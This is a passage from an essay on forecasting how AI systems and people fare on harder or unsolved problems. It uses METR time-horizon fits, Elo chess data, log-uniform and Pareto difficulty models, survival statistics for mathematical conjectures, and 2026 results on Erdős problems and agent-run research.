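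To compare the fits, METR repeatedly left out a family of similar tasks and predicted its results from the rest. The most accurate method was a logistic curve with the same slope for every AI system. METR concluded that estimating a separate slope for each system added noise that outweighed the benefit, which supports borrowing a slope for the solver in the running example. The Weibull curve and most of the other logistic fits did about equally well. But most of the omitted families had tasks no longer than those that remained, so this mainly tested interpolation.

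Human times are an imperfect measure of difficulty, and errors in recording or estimating them also change the shape of the curve. METR estimates that 80% of individual human timings are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks recorded as longest are disproportionately ones whose recorded times are too long, so success on them can make a system look more capable than it is.

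To correct for this, METR added more noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated backwards to zero noise. The correction lowered Opus 4.6's 50% horizon to between about seven and eight hours with each of four curves, so their estimates were closer together. METR stresses that the correction is very uncertain because it also extrapolates beyond the data.

The most extreme result comes from *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, which proposed comparing AI systems with METR's human testers rather than with a fixed success rate. The horizon is then the task length at which the AI system's success curve crosses the human one. On METR's logistic fits, the logarithm of the odds falls in a straight line with each doubling of length, so the crossing point is

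horizon in minutes = 2^((human intercept − AI intercept)/(AI slope − human slope))

GPT-5 had a higher success rate than the human testers on one-minute tasks, but its rate fell faster as tasks got longer, and the curves crossed at 269 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5's slope was −0.40 per doubling of task length, compared with about −0.39 for people. Because these slopes were nearly equal, the curves crossed at 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years.

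The calculation came with a warning against taking this figure literally. When two curves are nearly parallel, a small error in either slope moves their crossing point a long way, and both curves predict almost no successes on such long tasks. METR also considered its human testers poorly motivated. If people could complete 50% of 16-hour tasks instead of the 22% from METR's fit, Opus 4.5's horizon by this measure would be 35.9 minutes. The fits were also made before METR corrected an error that had made its curves too shallow, which is another reason not to trust a result that depends on a tiny difference in slope.

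Even the claim that Opus 4.5's curve resembles the human one depends on the choice of formula. Ord expected its Weibull shape to be close to the human value because the model had a long 50% horizon but an unremarkable 80% horizon. Instead, Hamilton's updated fit gave it a shape similar to that of other AI systems, which puzzled Ord.

### A test from chess

Chess provides a much larger test of a logistic curve far from even odds. On the Elo scale, which uses the same curve, the 64-hour target is about 480 points above the solver. Tournaments have produced many thousands of games this one-sided.

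In *The Elo rating system*, the statistician Jeff Sonas (2011) analysed 1.54 million games from 2007 to 2010 that the World Chess Federation, FIDE, used for its ratings. FIDE treated every rating gap above 400 points as 400, so it never expected the stronger player to score more than 92%, counting a draw as half a win. In 836 games with a gap of exactly 400 points, the stronger players scored only 88.2%. Stronger players scored more as the gap grew, typically reaching 98% to 100% at gaps of 700 to 900 points. Sonas found that the logistic curve matched the results closely once he multiplied every rating gap by five-sixths.

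By 2017–2019, the ratings exaggerated differences between players even more. *What's Wrong With the Elo System?* (Sonas, 2020) reports how players rated 1900–1999 did against much weaker opponents. The table shows the weaker players' scores alongside the Elo formula's predictions without FIDE's 400-point limit.

| Weaker player's rating | Approximate gap | Elo prediction | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
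| 1400s | 500 | 5.3% | 13.4% |
| 1100s | 800 | 1.0% | 4% |
| 1000s | 900 | 0.6% | 3% |

The predictions were too low by a factor of 2.5 at a gap of 500 points and about five at 900. Most of the error came from the scale. Multiplying the gaps by 0.65, the factor that matches the result at 500 points, gives predictions of 4.8% at 800 points and 3.4% at 900. Both are close to the actual scores, so the logistic curve stayed accurate beyond 500 points once the scale was corrected. Shrinking the gap between the solver and the 64-hour target by the same factor would raise the forecast from 5.9% to about 14%.

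In *Compression and Calculation Improvements*, Sonas (2024) blamed the stretched scale mainly on newcomers whose first ratings were too low. They took points from established players, who then took points from others. Among players rated between 1000 and 2000, he estimated that real differences in strength were only about 60% of the differences in rating. FIDE compressed these ratings in March 2024 so that results would match its table again. This raised a rating of 1000 to 1400. In *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, Milvang (2024) similarly adjusted the ratings in 7.7 million earlier games. A logistic model that allowed for draws and White's advantage then worked well for ratings between 1600 and 2400.

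In 2002, Sonas had recommended a straight line instead of the logistic curve, with the weaker player's expected score levelling off at 0.33% for gaps above 425 points. He later realised he had reached this conclusion because his data covered only the strongest players. In 2011, results between players rated at least 2200 still seemed to follow a straight line, but the curve was clear in the full set of games, where players 400 points below their opponents scored about 12%.

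Predicting results between chess players 900 points apart is still easier than predicting success on 64-hour tasks, because games against opponents rated between the two players connect them, while the solver has no results between four and 64 hours. A weak chess player can also win because a strong opponent blunders, but a hard task has no opponent whose mistakes could make it easier.

The direction of the error can also differ between groups of players. In *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, Berg analysed about 2.1 million games between people rated at least 2000 and nearly 100,000 between chess programs rated above 2900. Among people, much weaker players scored better than the Elo formula predicted, but among programs they scored worse. A forecaster who used the human results to adjust predictions for programs would therefore have made those predictions less accurate.

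## Estimating the chance of solving a problem of unknown difficulty

A forecaster can use human time to place the 64-hour project on the difficulty scale, but not a conjecture that nobody has proved. If they don't know whether a proof needs a hundred hours of work or a hundred thousand, they can't read the chance of success off a single point on a success curve. They can instead spread the probability over all the difficulties the problem might have, then remove the part that past failures have ruled out.

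### A difficulty that could be anywhere

In 2014, the Oxford researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed a simple model of problems of unknown difficulty. Each problem has a threshold D, and the solver succeeds once the total hours of work reach D. Nobody knows D in advance, so the chance of success within z hours is the probability that D is at most z. The model leaves out luck and the quality of the work, which also matter.

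The model is for problems whose difficulty is unknown even to the nearest factor of ten. Cotton-Barratt's rough test is that no tenfold range of difficulty should have more than about a 30% chance of containing D. A smooth distribution that wide is fairly flat on a logarithmic scale, so he treats it as completely flat between a smallest plausible difficulty x and a largest plausible difficulty y. This is the log-uniform distribution, and it gives

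chance of success by z hours = log(z/x)/log(y/x)

Suppose a conjecture might take anywhere from 10 to 1,000,000 hours to prove. That range covers five factors of ten, so each one adds 20 percentage points to the chance of a proof. The chance is 20% by 100 hours, 40% by 1,000 and 60% by 10,000.

Now suppose a mathematician has worked for 1,000 hours without success. This rules out every difficulty below 1,000 hours, so the remaining probability is spread over the three factors of ten between 1,000 hours and the upper limit y. Doubling the total to 2,000 hours covers 0.30 of a factor of ten, so the chance of success is 0.30/3, or 10%. The lower limit x no longer affects this chance, but y does. The chance would be 15% if y were 100,000 hours and 5% if it were a billion.

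A single best guess at D leaves out most of this uncertainty. After 1,000 fruitless hours, the median difficulty in the example is about 32,000 hours. A forecaster who treated that figure as a fact would call another 1,000 hours pointless, though they would have a 10% chance of solving the problem. finm (2024) warns of the opposite mistake in *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, which uses the same log-uniform model. Someone who puts D at 1,500 hours may feel sure that another 1,000 hours will solve the problem, even though they don't know D to within a factor of a hundred. Cotton-Barratt replied that the error can go either way.

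The flat distribution represents ignorance, so anything the forecaster knows about the structure of the problem should change it. Spending on a COVID-19 vaccine started at zero, and going from $1 million to $2 million had almost no chance of getting a vaccine to billions of people. A log-uniform model would give that doubling the same prior probability of success as any other doubling in its range. Knowledge can also set an upper limit on difficulty. If a computer search would certainly settle a conjecture within 100,000 hours, the forecaster should move any probability assigned to greater difficulties to 100,000 hours.

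### The Pareto alternative

A log-uniform distribution needs an upper limit, and it behaves oddly close to it. If the conjecture were still unproved after 500,000 hours, the model would give a 100% chance of a proof in the next 500,000. The Pareto distribution has no such edge. After z fruitless hours,

chance that the problem is still unsolved at z′ hours = (z/z′)^α

Under the Pareto distribution, the chance that the next doubling succeeds is 1 − 2^(−α), however much work has already failed. The shape parameter α therefore plays the role that the upper limit plays in the log-uniform model. An α of 0.15 matches that model's 10% chance after 1,000 hours, but the two models then diverge. The chance of a proof by 1,000,000 hours is about 65% under the Pareto distribution and 100% under the log-uniform one.

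*Predicting AGI* (Fallenstein and Mennen, 2013) proposed the Pareto distribution for a question about artificial general intelligence (AGI) and gave three justifications. The first comes from dimensional analysis. A forecaster with no idea of a problem's scale shouldn't get a different answer by counting in days instead of hours, and a power law meets that condition. The second starts from a constant but unknown hazard rate of success, similar to Laplace's rule. The third connects the Pareto distribution to the family of stable distributions.

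MIRI's *New Paper* explains that the forecast was for when researchers would have a clear idea of how much further progress AGI needs, the point at which AI "will start taxiing to the runway", rather than for when AGI would arrive. The forecasters concluded that a Pareto distribution favours short-term strategies more than a less skewed distribution with the same median. For example, with α = 1 and ten years of work already done, the median wait is another ten years, but there is a 9% chance of success in the next year.

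None of these justifications determines α. Cotton-Barratt thought one might estimate it from a very broad class of problems that people have solved, and that most forecasters would find it easier to name the largest plausible difficulty.

### When the problem may be impossible

Both models assume that any problem can be solved with enough work. But some problems have no solution, and a forecaster can allow for this by giving some probability to an infinite D.

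Suppose the forecaster starts with a 30% chance that the conjecture has no proof, and spreads the other 70% log-uniformly as before. Failure in the first 1,000 hours rules out 40% of that 70%, which leaves 42%. The 30% stays, since failure is certain if no proof exists. The chance that the conjecture is impossible to prove has risen to 0.30/(0.30 + 0.42), or 42%. The prior probability of finding a proof during the next doubling of hours was 0.70 × 0.06, or 4.2%. Dividing by the remaining 0.72 gives 5.9%, compared with 10% for a problem that is certain to have a solution.

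| Fruitless hours so far | Next doubling succeeds, if surely solvable | Next doubling succeeds, with a 30% prior chance of impossibility | Any later success, with the same 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.0% | 4.2% | 70% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 5.9% | 58% |
| 100,000 | 30% | 9.6% | 32% |
| 500,000 | 100% | 12% | 12% |

As failures accumulate, the next doubling becomes more likely to succeed, while success overall becomes less likely. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994) discuss the same effect, which people find counterintuitive, in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*. In a version from Cut the Knot's *Diminishing Hopes*, a document has an 80% chance of being in one of a desk's eight drawers and a 20% chance of being somewhere else. Before the search, each drawer has a 10% chance of containing it. After six empty drawers, the next one has a 25% chance, but the chance that the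 document is in the desk at all has fallen to 50%.

The encouraging column of the table gives the chance of solving the problem during the next doubling of total work, and each doubling takes longer than the last. The chance of solving it in the next single hour is roughly 0.6% after 10 hours of work and under 0.01% after 1,000.

"Impossible" also needs a definition, because its meaning depends on what counts as a solution. If only a proof counts, a false conjecture is impossible to solve. If a disproof also counts, only a conjecture that nobody can settle either way is impossible, so the prior chance of impossibility should be much lower.

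### Solved parts and failed approaches

Suppose a mathematician has proved four of the five lemmas she needs, in 500 hours altogether, and the difficulty of the fifth is log-uniform from 10 to 1,000,000 hours, whatever the other four were like. She has only a 22% chance of proving it within 125 hours, and a 46% chance of needing more than 5,000, ten times as long as she has spent so far. If she judged her progress by counting lemmas, she would estimate that she was 80% done and needed about 125 hours more.

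When difficulties vary this widely, one part usually accounts for most of the total. Hilton used the same idea to derive the log-logistic curve from the hardest step of a task. Solved parts are better evidence if the parts are alike, as when someone proofreads a long book a page at a time. They are worse evidence if the solver did the easy parts first, because the remaining part is then probably harder than average.

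Failed attempts are also ambiguous, because the problem may be hard or the approach may be wrong. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models a solver who can spend resources to think of new approaches. Each approach is either valid or flawed, and the solver can't see which. Only work on a valid approach can succeed, and it does so at a steady average rate that is higher if the problem is easy.

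If the solver knows how hard the problem is, the best plan is to give each approach a fixed amount of work and then drop it for good, but if the difficulty is unknown, the best plan includes returning to earlier approaches. In one of Wu's examples, each approach has a 75% chance of being valid, the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard, and success comes twice as fast on an easy problem. The solver works on one approach for 1.06 units of time, then on a new one for the same time. After the first stretch, the chance that the first approach is valid has fallen from 75% to 41%. Failure on the second approach raises it to 43%, because the problem now seems more likely to be hard, which would explain why a valid approach hadn't worked yet. The solver then splits the work between both approaches for a while before thinking of a third.

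A forecaster therefore needs to know how many different approaches have been tried, not just how many hours were spent. Suppose each approach has a 25% chance of being valid and, as before, the problem has a 30% chance of being impossible. Exhausting one approach raises the chance of impossibility to only 36%, even if it took 10,000 hours, because the approach was probably invalid anyway. Exhausting five raises it to 64%, and ten to 88%. A conjecture that a hundred people have tried to prove in the same way may therefore be more promising than one that ten people have tried to prove in ten different ways.

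Wu also finds that the solver should never stop looking for new approaches if hard problems merely take longer to solve, but should give up after a limited number of approaches if hard problems can't be solved at all.

### How widely problems differ

The forecasts so far depend on how widely difficulty is spread, which people disagree about. One argument concerns tractability, which EA Forum's *Tractability* defines as how far a given increase in resources would go towards solving a problem. If the problem is all-or-nothing and the increase is a doubling, tractability is the chance that the next doubling solves it. Thomas Kwa argued in 2022 that, under certain assumptions, the tractability of most problems falls within a 100-fold range.

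Kwa took a 10% chance of success per doubling of resources as a baseline. A problem can't be much more than ten times as tractable as that, because at ten times, one doubling would be certain to solve it. A problem ten times less tractable would need about ten doublings, or a thousand times the resources, for a 10% chance. Kwa thought that most solvable problems are more tractable than this, and that a thousand times the present resources would give humanity much more than a 10% chance of proving the Riemann hypothesis.

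The log-uniform model partly supports Kwa. For the next doubling of effort to have only a 1% chance of solving the problem, the remaining range of difficulty would have to cover 30 factors of ten. It is hard to think of a conjecture that might need anywhere from 1,000 to 10³³ hours. But the chance can fall to 1% much more easily if the problem may be impossible. If the next doubling would have a 10% chance of solving a solvable problem, a 90% chance that the problem is impossible lowers the overall chance to 1%. Kwa accordingly made exceptions for problems that may have no solution, problems that nobody has a plan for attacking, and problems where returns to effort clearly aren't logarithmic.

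One critic asked whether he was assuming his conclusion, since it depends mostly on logarithmic returns. Others tested the claim by asking whether a high-school student who has spent 100 hours on a mathematics problem without success has at least a 1% chance of solving it in the next 100. One commenter thought so, because the student might find a trick. Another thought the chance could reasonably be below 1% if the student had tried every tool they knew and couldn't learn new ones. That seems right, and it means that the 100-fold range excludes many of the problems a forecaster most wants help with, because a solver who has run out of ideas has no plan of attack.

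The AI safety researcher John Wentworth's 2022 post *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds* is about a portable air conditioner with an average rating of 4.7 stars. As it blows hot air out of the window through its one hose, it draws hot air from outside into the rest of the house. Wentworth's follow-up, *Preregistration*, calls this a major problem that most people won't notice and that therefore never gets fixed. A more extreme view, offered in defence of the first post in the discussion under it, is that people notice nearly all problems within minutes or not at all. On this view, people either have the mental tools to ask the right question or they don't, and most adults rarely acquire new ones.

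One objector cited malaria, which the Romans came to connect with bad air over time, even though they didn't know how it spread. He also pointed out that specialists aren't like most people. His strongest point was that assigning some probability to a problem never being solved explains why some problems stay unsolved for good, but not why the others should take minutes rather than decades.

This disagreement matters a great deal once a problem has gone unsolved for a while. Suppose again that 30% of problems are impossible, but that all the others take under 100 hours. After 1,000 fruitless hours, the chance of success is zero, whereas the log-uniform model gave 5.9% for the next doubling of the time spent alone. The air conditioner example is weak evidence that the chance is zero, because the owners weren't looking for a fault, while mathematicians know exactly which statement they are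 trying to prove.

Mathematics offers some support for a lopsided distribution. *Computer Runtimes and the Length of Proofs* (2012) reports that an automatic prover settled 89,145 of 97,727 small logical formulas, or 91%, in a single step, with a long tail of slower ones. But one-step formulas are not open problems, and a forecaster needs to know about the statements that survive the first serious attempts.

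### How long conjectures stay open

*Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) lists the dates of several famous conjectures and their proofs. The Adams conjecture took eight years to prove (1963 to 1971), the Weil conjectures 24, the Burnside conjecture 60 and the Heawood conjecture 78. So the idea that problems are solved quickly or never is wrong for at least some famous conjectures. But we can't tell from these four successes how many conjectures from the same years are still open.

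A larger dataset from the research group AI Impacts includes the open ones. Bergal, in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, describes how the group collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia in 2014 and updated the list in 2020. To use open conjectures, whose final waiting times nobody knows, it applied the Kaplan–Meier estimator:

share still open at age t = product of (1 − resolved at that age ÷ still open just before that age), over all ages up to t

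If 50 conjectures reach the age of 80 and mathematicians resolve one of them at that age, we multiply the running product by 49/50. A conjecture that is 60 years old and still open is counted in every step up to age 60 and is not counted after that. Excluding such conjectures would make conjectures look easier to resolve than they are.

The result fits an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years, or a 0.6% chance of resolution each year. Bergal warns that the list contains only conjectures that people remember. Solved conjectures may be more memorable than unsolved ones of the same age, which would make the estimated half-life too short. Especially hard conjectures may also be more notable, which would make it too long.

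*On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (Hisano and Sornette, 2012) studies 144 conjectures, 60 settled and 84 open. An exponential curve with a 1% chance of proof per year, which gives a half-life of 69 years, fitted reasonably well, but three other families of curves fitted about as well. Hisano and Sornette also found signs that the list was missing many conjectures, probably ones that were settled within a few years or decades, before becoming famous. The data therefore can't show how many problems are solved quickly.

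A constant yearly chance of success can be consistent with the log-uniform and Pareto models, in which each further hour of work is generally less likely to succeed than the last, because the number of mathematicians has grown. Hisano and Sornette use world population, which grew by just under 2% a year, as a stand-in for that number. If the work on each conjecture also grew by 2% a year, the total would eventually double about every 35 years, and a half-life of 117 years would mean a chance of about 19% per doubling. A Pareto distribution with α near 0.3 predicts the same chance. Kwa used a similar argument to defend logarithmic returns.

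This argument has a gap, because the number of new conjectures also grew by about 2% a year. If mathematicians divided their time among more conjectures, the work on each one may not have grown at all. The same data would then suggest a constant chance of success per hour of work, with no decline as failures accumulate. We can't tell from either dataset, because neither records the hours spent on each conjecture.

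Such data can easily mislead, as forecasts for the P versus NP problem show. The problem asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. In 2010, Samuel Arbesman and Rachel Courtland estimated a 50% chance of a solution by 2024, based on how long 18 other problems had taken to solve. Readers objected that the sample left out every unsolved problem. Hisano and Sornette lowered the estimate to 41%. No proof had been accepted by the end of 2024.

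That outcome is only weak evidence against a forecast of 41%, but the forecast still looks too high. A 1% yearly chance gives 41% over the 53 years from 1971, when Stephen Cook posed the problem, to 2024. By 2012, however, the problem had already gone unsolved for 41 of those years, and the same rate gives only 11% over the remaining 12. Hisano and Sornette say they also allowed for the growing number of mathematicians, so the match with 41% may be a coincidence. Even so, a 41% chance over 12 years would require a yearly chance of more than 4%, four times their own estimate.

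### Laplace's rule over time

A forecaster with no data on other conjectures might use Laplace's rule of succession, counting each year without a proof as a failed trial. The rule gives a conjecture open for n years a 1/(n + 2) chance of being proved in the next year, which is 4.5% after 20 years and 0.5% after 200.

But the choice of a year as the trial is arbitrary. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) illustrates the problem using two seismologists whose region has had no earthquake for ten years. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets a 1/3 chance of an earthquake in the next decade. The other treats each year as a trial and gets 10/21, or 48%, for the same period. They disagree because they started from different priors. Before any data, the uniform prior gives a 1/2 chance of a quiet decade if the trial is a decade, but only 1/11 if the trial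 is a year.

Dividing the decade into N equal parts gives a chance of N/(2N + 1), which approaches 1/2 as the parts get shorter. Sevilla and Erdil recommend using that limit. If nothing has happened in a time T,

chance of nothing in a further time t = 1/(1 + t/T)

The new formula depends only on the ratio of the two times, so the unit cancels out. When counting, the choice of unit matters little for old conjectures. For a conjecture that has been open for 20 years, counting in years gives a 4.5% chance of a solution in the next year, and the new formula gives 4.8%. For a conjecture that has been open for only one year, the figures are 33% and 50%.

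The new formula is also a Pareto distribution with α = 1, so it always gives a 50% chance that the problem will be solved before the waiting time doubles. That is much higher than the 19% per doubling estimated from the AI Impacts data, though that figure is for doublings of work rather than time. Sevilla and Erdil warn that the formula does badly when the record is short and there is good reason to expect a long wait. For example, it gives a conjecture posed yesterday a 50% chance of being proved by tomorrow.

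A common fix is to add m imaginary years of failure to the n observed ones, so that the chance of a solution in the next year becomes 1/(n + m + 2). With m = 98, a new conjecture has a 1% chance of being solved in its first year. The forecaster needs some basis for choosing m, such as the record of similar conjectures, so the rule now requires prior knowledge.

The forecaster Nuño Sempere set up a direct test of Laplace's unrepaired rule in *Measure is unceasing* (2023). He listed 206 open conjectures from Wikipedia with the year each was posed, and used the rule to predict how many would be resolved. The table compares his predictions with the number expected at the two constant rates, if those rates apply to his list.

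| Years from January 2023 | Laplace's rule, 90% range | Half-life of 117 years | 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 to 16 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 11 to 24 | 6 | 10 |
| 10 | 23 to 40 | 12 | 20 |

The three-year period ended in January 2026, but Sempere doesn't appear to have published a count. It might not have helped much in choosing between the three, since six solutions would be unremarkable under any of them. The ten-year count should separate Laplace's rule from the 117-year half-life much more clearly. Sempere also suggested the quicker test of taking Wikipedia's list from 2015, choosing the number of imaginary failures that fits the solutions up to 2018, and checking whether that number predicts the solutions up to 2022. That test also ends before AI systems began to solve open problems. Solutions by AI could raise the later counts for reasons unrelated to how long a conjecture has been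 open.

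## How predictions about harder problems have turned out

Researchers can test forecasts about harder problems in two ways. One is to give the same solver harder tasks, as in the running example. The other is to give the same tasks to better solvers, as when a new AI system attempts problems that older ones failed to solve. Forecasts based on a run of wins on easier tasks tend to be too high in the first test, and forecasts based on a run of losses by earlier solvers tend to be too low in the second.

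### One AI system on two sets of problems

In September 2026, the technology outlet QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems with known answers. The same month, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reported that a pre-release version of Astra had solved two of 68 open Erdős problems, or 3% (95% interval about 0.4% to 10%), with one attempt and at most $300 per problem. Four other AI models solved none.

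Nobody could have predicted Astra's 3% on the Erdős problems from its 97.6% on Tier 4 alone. A score near 100% shows that the solver's ability is well above the difficulty of the tasks, but not how much harder they must get before its success rate falls. Astra's odds of success were about 41 to 1 on Tier 4 and 1 to 33 on the Erdős problems, a gap of about 7.2 units of difficulty in the one-parameter model. In the running example, tasks would have to be more than a thousand times as long to lower the odds that much.

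Some of the gap may come from the required proof format rather than the difficulty of the mathematics. Epoch required the model to write its solutions in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Writing a proof in Lean can take far more work than finding it. When an OpenAI model resolved another Erdős problem, the unit distance conjecture, its proof was 18 pages long, but a later Lean version had 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the proof relied on. Astra may therefore have scored low partly because it found some correct arguments but didn't have the budget to formalise them.

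The First Proof project avoids this problem by having expert referees judge proofs in ordinary language. Its ten problems came from mathematicians who had already solved them but hadn't published the solutions. Adamczewski and Bloom report that in the second round, for seven of the ten problems, at least one of the four AI systems tested received a passing grade. Any single system may have passed on fewer. Still, this suggests that AI systems can often write new research-level proofs when a short proof is known to exist. Nobody knew whether short proofs existed for the Erdős problems, which Bloom had picked from 652 open ones because they seemed difficult and interesting.

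The count of two also depends on the budget. Astra's prices weren't public at the time, and Epoch's software recorded its costs at about half the real price, so the failed attempts cost up to $572 each. During this run Astra also disproved problem 1, which Erdős had worked on since 1931, but Epoch didn't count this solution because it cost $405, which was over the $300 limit. With a limit of $600, the score would have been three out of 68.

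Epoch then made further attempts with larger budgets and different agent setups. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the 68 problems at least once:

| Problem | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 |
| 56 others, together | 0 of 172 |

Pooling these attempts gives a success rate of 7% (14 of 192), which is far too low for problem 74 and probably too high for most of the 56 that Astra never solved. If Astra had even a 2% chance per attempt on those 56 problems, it would fail all 172 attempts only about 3% of the time. The problems also aren't fully independent, since seven of the 68 concern the same type of number set and another three are versions of one question about colouring the plane.

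Adamczewski and Bloom calculate that solutions in the original run cost about $10,000 each on average. That figure is correct for the run but is a poor forecast of the cost of the next solution, because a second run would mostly solve the same problems again. The further attempts cost about $200,000 and raised the number of problems solved from two to five, so each additional solution cost nearly $70,000.

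### Two unpublished research questions

Original research is harder to score, because no program can check whether a paper is worth publishing. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model that works on tables receives data unlike what it was built for. For each question, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model usage and separate funds for computing. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

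The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and fixed every technical problem themselves except one bug in their harness. But the authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents had started with ideas similar to the authors', then dropped the most ambitious ones after small, weak experiments. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that human experts later criticised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats rather than changing their approach. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

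Success at engineering predicted these results poorly, as with METR's tasks that required judgment. The agents failed at judging which ideas deserved more work and when to start again, so the research questions differed from the engineering tasks in kind as well as length.

Two rejections show very little about how often such agents would succeed. An agent with a 50% chance of acceptance would have both papers rejected a quarter of the time, and the 95% interval for the acceptance rate runs from 0% to 84%. The low scores are better evidence than the count, because neither paper came close to acceptance. Kirgis and colleagues also repeated one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness and saw similar failures. This makes it less likely that one model or harness caused the failures, but it doesn't add a third question. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers,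 and may have preferred their own approach. Two of the researchers described the study in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published by AI as Normal Technology, but two questions are too few to support a title that general.

Twelve of the study's coauthors predicted the results before seeing any. Their median estimate was that each paper had a 30% chance of at least a weak acceptance. Both papers were rejected, but this is weak evidence about whether the estimate was right, since two independent papers with that chance would both be rejected 49% of the time. Ten of the 12 correctly expected the agents to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid. But nine of the 11 who answered a question about engineering were too pessimistic, expecting the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

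### The same problems with better solvers

When Epoch launched FrontierMath Tier 4 in July 2025, the best AI system scored about 5%. Fourteen months later, Astra scored 97.6%. The two scores come from different versions of the test, because Epoch found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and replaced the original 50 Tier 4 problems with a corrected set of 43. Some of the early failures may have been correct answers that Epoch marked wrong. But even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had errors, and the first system had answered all of those correctly and been marked wrong, its corrected score would have been below 50%.

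In the one-parameter model, the best system's ability rose by about 6.6 units in those 14 months, nearly as much as the 7.2-unit gap in difficulty between Tier 4 and the Erdős problems. Both figures are rough, because one more success or failure changes the odds a lot when a score is close to 0% or 100%. They still show how a forecaster could be badly wrong in either direction, by expecting Astra to do well on the Erdős problems or by expecting Tier 4 to stay out of reach.

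Other solvers have since solved some of the Erdős problems too. All 68 were open in August 2026, and by 29 October, Epoch AI listed 17 as solved, including the five from Astra. At the rate of 0.6% a year that AI Impacts estimated from older conjectures, the chance of even one solution among the 68 in three months would have been about 10%.

Many of the 17 solutions came from OpenAI's October release of over 700 proofs. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI credits an unreleased model with 372 results that resolve open problems or make substantial progress on them, almost all from one agent and one prompt. But Epoch's list includes solutions by anyone, at any cost and after any number of attempts, so 17 out of 68 isn't that model's success rate. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reported in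 August that OpenAI had admitted failing on other major problems but had not said how many.

Epoch's record of 172 failures on 56 problems was a poor guide to whether anyone would solve the remaining problems soon. On 1 September, 63 of the 68 problems were unsolved in Epoch's tests, and within two months 12 of those 63 had solutions. The record may still be a good guide to how the same version of Astra would do on another attempt with a similar budget.

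Success rates can also hide progress when the problems get harder. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* reported in January 2026 that Tao thought AI tools could solve only about 1% to 2% of the open Erdős problems with minimal human help. Astra's success rate in September was only slightly higher, at 3%, but its problems were much harder. Tao's estimate covered all open Erdős problems, whose difficulty he says varies by several orders of magnitude. Many of the easier ones had never received serious attention. Bloom estimated that by August, AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems as significant and difficult as those in Epoch's set.

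### Forecasts that were too low

Expert forecasters have also underestimated how fast scores would rise. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* expected the best AI system to score 14% in 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems, and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one calendar quarter's problems, years ahead of that forecast. The institute concluded that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress, an error it had earlier found on three other benchmarks among both experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records of predicting world events).

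The Forecasting Research Institute's later survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, asked how long the best 80% time horizon would be at the end of 2026. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey ran in the spring. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. To reach 3.4 hours in about eight months, the horizon would have to double roughly every seven months. If it doubled every four months, the rate Newsroom America reports for the leading models, it would reach six hours. The forecasts may be too low again, but the question doesn't close until the end of the year.

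Benjamin Todd compared a wider range of forecasts with 18 months of AI progress in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He reports that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. In March 2025, Todd had argued that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing the industry's hype. His own forecasts for the end of 2026 also turned out too low.

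These comparisons probably exaggerate how often forecasts are too low. People who design a new benchmark usually want problems that current systems can't solve, so the first scores are low and have a lot of room to rise. Benchmarks also attract more attention when scores rise quickly than when they stay flat.

### Forecasts that were too high

Todd found that AI company leaders were the main group whose forecasts were too high, though only slightly. Events they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

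Forecasts did much worse in the AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). It had settled five forecasts by September, and only one had come true, the prediction that an AI system would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The other four overestimated AI's progress. They predicted that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021, write 90% of code by 2025 and be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and that AI agents would join the workforce that year. But the site collects the most prominent public predictions, which are likely to be bolder than most, and five cases are too few to estimate how often AI forecasts come true.

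The forecasts that were too high also required more to be true than the ones that were too low. Someone predicting a benchmark score has to estimate how soon solvers will be able to handle a fixed set of tasks that a program can mark. Someone predicting the end of radiology as a profession also assumes that a system that does well on tests can handle the rest of the job. Benchmark progress can therefore be faster than most people expected while AI takes over whole jobs more slowly than its promoters promised.

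### When success carries over

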